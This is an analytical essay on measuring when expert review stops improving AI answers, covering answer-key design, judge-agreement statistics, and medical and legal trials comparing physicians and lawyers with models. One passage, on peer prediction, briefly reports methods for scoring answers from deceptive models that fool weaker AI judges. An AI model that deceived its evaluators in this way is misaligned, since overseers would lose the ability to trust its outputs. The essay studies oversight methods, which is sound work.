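People measure the strength of chess engines by having them play each other. Manheim says this is how we know that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, to become much stronger than the best human players. A grandmaster could not necessarily tell from playing an engine whether it was slightly or vastly stronger.

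An answer key written by a weaker judge can rank better models below worse ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider models that answer yes-or-no questions and are right wherever the key is right, and on some further questions too. They prove that the key ranks these models in exactly the reverse order, because the models differ from the key only where it is wrong, so every extra right answer loses the model a mark. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, but when the team used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade ten better-known models on a general-knowledge test, the ranking was badly scrambled.

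In chess, as in Go, the rules decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on expert judgment. A match between an engine alone and an engine with a human reviewer could therefore measure the gain from review. But the result doesn't show which moves were good, and calculating the catch rate and false-override rate requires a verdict on each move.

In blind comparisons such as those in GDPval, experts choose the winner, so the comparisons are closer to grading by grandmasters than to games between engines. Where there is no game to win, Manheim's examples differ in how easily people could tell that a model had surpassed experts. He accepts that people can check mathematics, and that accident counts show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, although cars that keep to the speed limit may never show how much safer they could be. If a model finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist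 can see one, the finding counts as a false alarm under an answer key written by radiologists. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, but Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check.

With enough money and time, a hospital could solve that problem by following up everyone the model flagged, including the patients its radiologists cleared. Manheim's argument is much stronger for treatment. If a model recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to prescribe it and never learn what it would have done. A randomised trial could compare the model's plans with the doctors' without anyone grading either, but doctors would have to agree to give treatments they consider mistaken. They are least likely to agree in the cases where a better model would differ most from them.

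### Six kinds of key

On the usual scale of label quality, as *SynthAVE* (2026) describes it, only labels that trusted experts have checked and adjudicated count as the gold standard. That scale ranks answer keys by how few errors they contain. For estimating when expert review stops improving on AI answers, it matters more whether the expert being tested shares those errors, so the table ranks keys by their independence from expert opinion, starting with the most independent.

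| Kind of key | What settles the answer | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | What eventually happened | Months or years of waiting | The decision changes the outcome, or nobody observes it |
| Machine-checked proof | A program that verifies every step | Putting the problem and its solution into formal language | The formal statement differs from the intended question |
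| Executed tests | Running the code | Writing good tests | Tests miss faults or reject valid solutions |
| Panel consensus | Agreement among several experts | Several specialists' time | The panel and the expert under test make the same mistakes |
| Single expert | One person's judgement | One specialist's time | Nobody can tell that person's errors from the truth |
| Another model | A model's answer | Very little | The two models make the same mistakes |

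Outcomes are the first choice of answer key because they don't depend on experts agreeing with them, but they are slow to arrive. A study with a year of follow-up measures how good a model was a year ago, and by then most users have moved to a newer one. Some outcomes can never be observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect would reoffend, which nobody can check if the suspect is in jail.

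Proofs and tests are faster, though someone still has to state the theorem or choose the test cases. After that, their opinion of a particular solution doesn't count. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it doesn't return 5 when given 15 and 20, it is wrong, even if reviewers like the code.

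Panels are often the only option where no outcome, proof or test exists. They are expensive to maintain when the answers are open-ended, because experts must grade each new model's answers. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to judge answers about business decisions, warns that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that the organisers lose access to the original group over time.

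Disagreement among experts limits how high their average accuracy can be. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, and any shared mistakes increase their agreement. So if experts agree on 81% of questions, their average accuracy can't be much above 90%. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a large panel, average accuracy is at most the square root of average agreement, provided that one expert being right does not make another less likely to be right. They also prove that a model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's pooled answers if, where the pooled answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake.

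Together the two limits give a one-sided test. If a model's rate of agreement with the panel is above the square-root ceiling on the experts' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average expert. On 10,000 sentence pairs that five people had labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other, Xu and colleagues put average human accuracy at no more than 90.4%, while a 2020 model agreed with the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. A forecaster can use this test to show that the parity date has passed, but a failed test does not show that it is still ahead, because experts who share many mistakes agree often, which raises their ceiling.

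Using a single expert as the key removes even this check, and gives that expert a score of 100%.

Another model is the last choice for an answer key because it has learned from human writing and ratings and tends to make the same mistakes as the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models shared errors more often. When one model's answers were used as the key, weaker models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, and stronger models scored too low.

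### Asking specialists what they can rule out

An expert who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out one of the options. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness but is sure it isn't a heart condition. The paper's method estimates a model's accuracy from such judgements alone.

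Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialty. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer; otherwise they can rule out one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, each of which is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

A model that knows the right answer never picks the ruled-out option, while a model that is wrong picks it one time in *K* − 1. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then

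accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85% accurate.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary label, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary labels for a model of accuracy *A* takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) of these labels. That is about 3.4 times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

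Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on benchmarks with known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options per run gave an average estimate of 92.7% for a small GPT-5 model, the same as the full key. On GPQA the estimate was 59.2%, compared with 59.5% with the full key, but the standard deviation was about nine points in each run, so the close match was partly luck. On a set of Japanese company reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimate was 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. Combining the two kinds of label worked better, cutting the standard deviation on medical abstracts from 0.96 points with ordinary labels alone to 0.73.

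The team generated all the labels from the known answers and asked no specialists, so these results test the statistical method but not how accurately specialists label cases. Real specialists will sometimes reject a case that belongs to their field. If they do so 5% of the time on four-option questions, about 1.6% of the "no" labels rule out the right answer. The formula triples that error, so a perfect model scores about 95%, as it did with the faulty key. The method therefore helps when specialists know their own fields much better than the whole question, but not when the model correctly identifies a heart condition that cardiologists miss.

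A forecaster could also apply the formula to the answers a reviewer changed. The estimated accuracy of the new answers gives the number of catches, and the estimated accuracy of the original answers gives the number of false overrides. But reviewers of a good model change few answers, so these estimates would be very noisy.

### What AI judges can establish without a key

Even without an answer key, disagreement between judges proves that at least one of them has made a mistake. If two AI judges mark 100 answers right or wrong and differ on 20, they have made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one of them is no more than 90% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this reasoning. Its method checks, for every possible mix of right answers, whether all the judges could meet a required standard. If no mix allows it, at least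 one judge falls short, but the method can't identify which. It can also treat a proposed answer key as one more test-taker, which takes little effort and can show that either the key or the judges must be wrong. Agreement proves less, because the method can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

Checking a model's answers for contradictions can also reveal errors without an expert. Fluri and colleagues gave the superhuman chess engine Leela positions in which rotating the board should make no difference, and found cases where rotation changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. When two estimates differ that much, at least one must be badly wrong. But a model that passes such checks may still be consistently mistaken.

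Agreement among judges is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ are as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their ten judges, built from five small open models, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were as informative as about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were as informative as about 1.4 independent judges. Changing the type of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for scoring.

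*Peer prediction* tries to extract more information from agreement. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), an answer earns a high score if seeing it helps a separate model predict what other models will answer. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes, while someone who misunderstands it has more trouble predicting correct answers. The method remained effective against deceptive models more than 100 times the size of the predicting model, whereas ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size. But it produces a ranking rather than a measure of accuracy, and its guarantees assume that the participants share background beliefs or form a large and varied pool. If most participants hold the same misconception, an answer that contains it will also help predict the others' answers.

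These methods are useful for discarding bad judges before paying experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checked five AI judges of a dental-hygiene coach for unusable scores, unusual disagreement and favouritism towards related models. The screening exposed answers that had been cut off and accusations of hallucination that only one judge made, but it could not show that any judge was clinically right. The paper proposes a final stage, not yet carried out, that would keep a judge if it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. That is sensible for a coach that should teach what experts teach, but using it to date the end of expert review would bring back the circularity of testing experts against expert opinion.

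Some trusted answers are therefore necessary, and AI judges can only partly replace them. Dorner and colleagues studied methods that use a small set of trusted answers to correct the bias in a large number of AI verdicts. They prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. With such a judge, a team that would otherwise need 1,000 biopsy results to measure a model's accuracy still needs at least 500, however many AI verdicts it adds.

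## Medicine

Since 2024, several randomised trials have compared physicians' diagnoses of the same patients with and without a language model, and have also scored the model alone. Most use vignettes, which are written accounts of patients that already include the history, examination findings and test results. This format suits a model that works from text, so the scores measure reasoning from a good summary more than skill in seeing patients.

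### Physicians with a model against the model alone

In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and others only the usual sources. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. A physician who copied GPT-4's answers would probably have scored higher than most colleagues who worked through the cases themselves.

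In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better way of working with the model would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training, worked through up to six of the vignettes from the 2024 trial. Some saw GPT-4's analysis first, while others answered before seeing it. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whose they were.

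The clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when GPT-4 gave a second opinion, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The group that saw GPT-4's analysis first did something close to expert review, since they read a finished answer and decided what to keep. GPT-4's own score came from 30 of its initial answers in that group, so the review started at about 87% and ended at about 85%. The scores showed no gain from review, though 30 answers to six cases are too few to rule out a small one.

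Individual clinicians did catch mistakes. GPT-4 described one patient as having a fever, and a clinician pointed out that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

In the other group, GPT-4 reviewed the clinicians' answers. After its second opinion, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. But seeing the clinician's answer first made GPT-4's analysis less independent. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A team that wants to measure error correlation therefore needs the model and the expert to each answer before seeing the other's answer.

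Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. Prior experience with generative AI may explain some of it, because 32% of participants in the 2024 trial were first-time users, compared with 8% in theirs.

A 2026 trial found no gain in accuracy when physicians had access to an AI diagnostic tool. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three published cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians with the tool put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those without it and 33.3% for the tool alone. Combining two sources can help most when they are about equally accurate, as the physicians and the tool were here, but the only clear gain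 was in speed, at 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

Physicians given the tool were right 22% of the time before they consulted it, and afterward their accuracy rose only to the tool's own level. This fits the researchers' finding of substantial over-reliance. The physicians' average confidence reached 57%, far above their accuracy. But only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, and the trial used only three cases, so it is weak evidence of what a specialist would catch.

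Pooled results mostly measure how much AI helps physicians. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that assistance had a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). A gain of that size would move a physician from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This is a reason to give physicians the tool, but it does not show whether physicians using the tool are more accurate than the tool alone.

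*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in the studies that tested both. The review covered only ten studies, and its estimates are very imprecise. AI assistance raised combined diagnosis and management scores by 4.9 points on average, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. In clinical documentation, factual error rates remained at about 26–36% even as quality improved, which suggests that the people checking the notes missed many errors.

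### OpenAI's tests of written answers

The most direct evidence on review comes from HealthBench, a test OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, with criteria for scoring each reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, although doctors who wrote answers unaided scored lowest. Review therefore still helped after the models had overtaken unaided doctors. By April 2025, the unedited answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

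The older models had already beaten unaided doctors, so the important change in those seven months was in how much doctors' edits improved the answers. That puts the date when editing stopped improving this kind of answer between September 2024 and April 2025, at least for these doctors and this scoring system. A firmer estimate would require scoring the same April answers before and after a doctor edited them. Such a fast change is plausible because the scores of OpenAI's models nearly doubled over roughly the same period, from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3.

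HealthBench Professional, a harder successor, tests consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with a medical search function. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the doctors at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. GPT-5 had already scored 46.2, so later versions of the model added only about two points, while the clinical product added about eleven. It is unclear how much of that eleven-point gain would carry over to real practice.

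In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), a panel of physicians compared model answers with answers by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free ChatGPT users, above the physicians' answers. The model also missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for context it needed.

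OpenAI designed these comparisons and ran its own models in them, which could bias the results in either direction. About a third of HealthBench Professional comes from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. That selection probably hurts the models more than the doctors. But OpenAI's physician network helps define good answers for both the tests and the models, so the models may have learned the examiners' preferences. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

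GPT-4.1 graded the original HealthBench answers, including its own. It agreed with doctors about as often as they agree with each other, but it could still slightly favor its own style. The June comparison used human judges, but judges can sometimes guess who wrote an answer even when they aren't told. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also scored above the doctors on HealthBench Professional, with 47.0, which is the best evidence that the models' lead isn't only a result of testing OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own benchmark.

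Before launching the clinical product, OpenAI had doctors test it in 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If that figure were exact, there would be only about 28 bad responses, and a reviewer's catch rate would have to be at least 249 times their false-override rate to avoid making the answers worse overall. But the doctors' own judgment was the standard for correctness, so the figure leaves out any errors they missed.

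### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, with jobs such as ranking the possible diagnoses, challenging the leading one and keeping costs down. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or system then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model, which has the whole case file, reveals only what they ask for. MAI-DxO running on o3 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% when set up for maximum accuracy. Physicians averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them reached 41%.

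The 21 physicians were all generalists, and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Microsoft relaxed this rule for the version it published in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the physicians' accuracy was 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. References closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

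The physicians still could not consult other doctors. In a hospital, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole team. Each case has a published answer because doctors eventually diagnosed it, so a comparison with a hospital team would look very different. The 2025 version also included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

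The grading looks more reliable than one might expect, given that an o3 model judged a system built on o3. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those, the judge had marked a correct diagnosis wrong.

These results suggest that a physician would find it hard to improve on MAI-DxO's diagnoses by reviewing them, though they can't show how much a review would add. Suppose a generalist with references is right on 36% of the hard cases and errs independently of the system. Only the physician would be right on about 6% of those cases, and only the system on about 53%. So when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times in ten. The physician would need to be very good at recognising the few cases where the system was wrong and they were right.

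In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a comparison of an OpenAI reasoning model and doctors that included real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. The model was therefore about 19 months old when the results were published.

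The table puts the main scores in order of date.

| Study | Physician alone | Model alone | Physician with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, December 2024–January 2025 | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Nori and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 80% | — |
| HealthBench Professional, 2026 (rubric scores) | 43.7 | 48.1 (59.0 in the clinical product) | — |
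| Rheumatology trial, 2026 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Microsoft, October 2026, hard cases | 36% | 83% | — |
| Microsoft, October 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | — |

The last column matters most for review, but it is blank for the strongest systems. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess, will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments, which could at least measure how much room physicians have to improve on its answers.

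### The prediction that physicians will lower accuracy

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working with or without it. Their claim covers taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They also predict that physicians who step in to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse.

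Much of Emanuel and colleagues' evidence compares physicians with models. On 377 complex cases, o3 put the right diagnosis first 60% of the time, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on a subset of the cases. In 159 simulated consultations with AMIE, a Google system, physician judges approved of its history-taking 85% of the time and of the human doctors' 50%. For the claim about review, Emanuel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 human–AI experiments from medicine and other fields, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician–AI teams did not outperform the AI alone.

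There are two proposed explanations for why review might do harm. One is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to overrule a program even after being told that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. It would raise the false-override rate. The other is *deskilling*, in which people who rely on AI get worse at doing the work themselves. Researchers have observed this in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Deskilling would lower the catch rate.

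The trials give only mixed support to the first explanation. Physicians using AI scored 16 points below the model in 2024, two to five points below it in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and level with it in the rheumatology trial. Those trials used different tools and two sets of cases, so they don't establish a trend. But the rheumatology researchers found that physicians over-relied on the tool far more often than they under-relied on it. As physicians get used to these tools, their review seems more likely to add nothing than to make the answers worse.

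Emanuel and colleagues also compare medicine with chess, but the comparison is more encouraging for physicians than they suggest. AI alone did not surpass the best teams of humans and computers until 2017, so people could improve on computers' play for about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. On HealthBench, physicians may have been able to improve on AI answers for less than a year.

The prediction conflicts with the positions of the main American physicians' organisations. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement, not replace, physicians' decision-making. These positions are partly about who should be in charge, so evidence about accuracy alone would not settle the disagreement.

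The evidence also has problems. Nearly all of it, epocrates points out, comes from vignettes and simulations, not live patients. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. Emanuel and colleagues dismissed it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but newer models have since replaced those in their preferred studies too. This inconsistency matters less than it might seem, since the successor to a model that beat physicians in 2024 is unlikely to lose to them. Emanuel and colleagues also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on intermittent atrial fibrillation and cases with unusual features. Two of Emanuel's coauthors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

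### What a written case leaves out

Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026). *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 simulation in which an early model's diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of its usual level when it had to question the patient itself. Results from Microsoft's tool, MAI-DxO, suggest that this weakness has shrunk considerably, but the simulated patients in its tests still answer in clear clinical language.

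Someone also has to examine the patient. MAI-DxO is given the findings when it asks for an abdominal examination, but in a hospital a physician has to press on the abdomen and recognise what they feel. That physician contributes to the diagnosis before the model answers, so a test of how well experts review the answer would miss the contribution. A physician who has met the patient may also know something that isn't in the record. The emergency physicians in Alur and colleagues' study similarly used information that the risk score lacked.

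*PhysicianBench* tests the work that follows a consultation. Its 100 tasks come from real requests by primary care physicians for specialist advice. A model has to search the patient's health record, decide what to do, place the orders and write the notes. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three attempts.

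These numbers look worse than they are, because a model must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints each. A model with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about 46% of the tasks. The study scored only models, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better.

GPT-5.5 rarely reached the wrong conclusion. More often it left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, or it wrote the right order in its notes but never placed it. Checking for such omissions can fix errors with little risk of creating new ones, because a physician who adds a missing dose isn't overruling a right answer. Some of this review may not need a physician for long, though, since a simple program could check whether every order in the notes also appears in the record.

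Treatment planning was the hardest task. The best model other than GPT-5.5 completed 23.5% of the treatment-planning tasks, compared with 43.6% of the diagnosis tasks. AI has done much better in simulated consultations. Epocrates reports that in AMIE's 159 encounters, the system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Choosing a suitable drug in a simulated consultation is probably easier than planning care for a real patient with years of records.

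Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In a 2023 trial described in Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This result is useful for patients, but it does not show that the AI chose better doses than a physician would have, since it may simply have adjusted them more often.

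Emanuel and colleagues make an exception to their prediction only for radiology, where they think physicians and AI still work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. How they work together also matters. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies in which physicians who saw the AI's reading first were drawn towards it. They describe a better arrangement from 2020, when Wilder and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue. The model concentrated on the cases where pathologists were weakest and learned when to pass a decision to them.

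### Verdicts by task

These conclusions are only about accuracy. Except for those on imaging, they are based mainly on studies of generalists and doctors in training, so they may underestimate specialists.

| Task | Model compared with physician | Value of a physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| Answering written health questions | Ahead by September 2024 | Probably stopped adding accuracy by April 2025 |
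| Diagnosing from a complete written case | Ahead in 2024 on general cases; level in the rheumatology trial | No measured gain over the model alone |
| Taking a history | Ahead in simulated consultations | Unmeasured |
| Diagnosing by asking questions and ordering tests | Far ahead of generalists working alone; untested against hospital teams | Unmeasured, but probably small for a generalist working alone |
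| Planning treatment and placing orders | Unclear, with frequent omissions by the best models | Probably still useful, mainly for filling gaps |
| Reading medical images | Not reliably ahead | Probably still useful |
| Physical examination | Language models cannot do it | The physician is needed to supply the findings |

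## Law

In law, as in medicine, many studies compare people with models, but few measure what people add when they review a model's answers. The best exception comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where reviewers may have added about one percentage point to the model's accuracy.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checks seven of these requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then asked each to review 12 cases with or without the assistant.

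| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence supports the amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Someone with knowledge signed a sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
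| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The assistant beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used the assistant beat the assistant alone on six, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Catching only half of them would have raised average accuracy by 3.7 points if the students had kept all of the assistant's right answers. Accuracy actually rose by about one point, so by the break-even formula the students must also have gotten wrong at least about 3% of the questions the assistant got right. They may have run out of time on some of these, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied.

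Experienced court attorneys might spoil fewer correct answers. But the answer key for each case was the majority view of three other law students, who followed guidelines that lawyers and court staff had helped write. If law students tend to make the same mistakes, this key makes the student reviewers' work look better than it was.

The students also had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. An attorney with four minutes to check an AI's recommendations might not catch many errors either.

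### Finding authority

In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four AI products and lawyers from a US firm on 200 American legal research questions. The lawyers could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged about 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Alexi, one of the vendors.

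Some of that gap may come from the lawyers' habit of writing short answers, which could leave out points in the reference answer. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types and matched or beat the products' average score on a quarter of the questions. So they had some room to improve the AI's answers, but the study did not ask them to review any.

Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling the unemployment insurance rules of all 50 states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used this compilation as the answer key for 1,647 yes-or-no questions. A research tool called STARA scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be the attorneys' omissions, including self-employment programs in five states. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's score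 to 92%.

STARA and the attorneys disagreed on about 17% of the yes-or-no questions, and exactly one of them was right each time. If the team's corrections were complete, STARA alone was right on about 9% of the questions and the attorneys alone on about 8%. They were therefore almost equally accurate, and a reviewer who always picked the correct answer could have raised STARA's score by about eight percentage points. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so an outside check of the disputed answers would be useful.

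Other tools did much worse on the same questions. Lexis+ AI scored 64% and Westlaw AI 58%, where answering yes every time would have scored 50%. The team did not make the same corrections for these two products, but corrections of that size would still leave them well behind. So the best tools match or beat lawyers at finding legal authority, but a lawyer using a weaker product has many errors to catch.

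### Extracting terms and drafting

An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks. An outsourcing firm supplied the lawyers, who did not know they were in a study. An AI judge scored the tools' and lawyers' answers against reference answers from law firms.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting information from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
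| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% |

Choosing the best of several tools after seeing the scores overstates the AI's performance, and the four-point lead on extraction is within the margin of error. The tools reliably copied out a single clause but often stopped after one when there were more. When asked for all the text about disclaimers of warranties, none of them found all three clauses. A reviewer could catch that error only by reading the contract.

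The tools are now almost two years old. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (April 2026) reported that Ivo, a specialised contract-review product, performed almost identically to an experienced attorney, though the article reads much like a press release. Models are probably better than lawyers at extracting facts and terms from documents. The Los Angeles experiment is the best evidence that review can still slightly improve a model's answers.

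AI and lawyers are closer in contract drafting. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test that compared AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers, who averaged ten years' experience, on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers as a group produced a reliable draft 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer 70%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3%. Gemini therefore beat the best lawyer by only one draft. The tasks were also ones that firms give to junior and mid-level lawyers, so the result is weak evidence about complicated negotiations.

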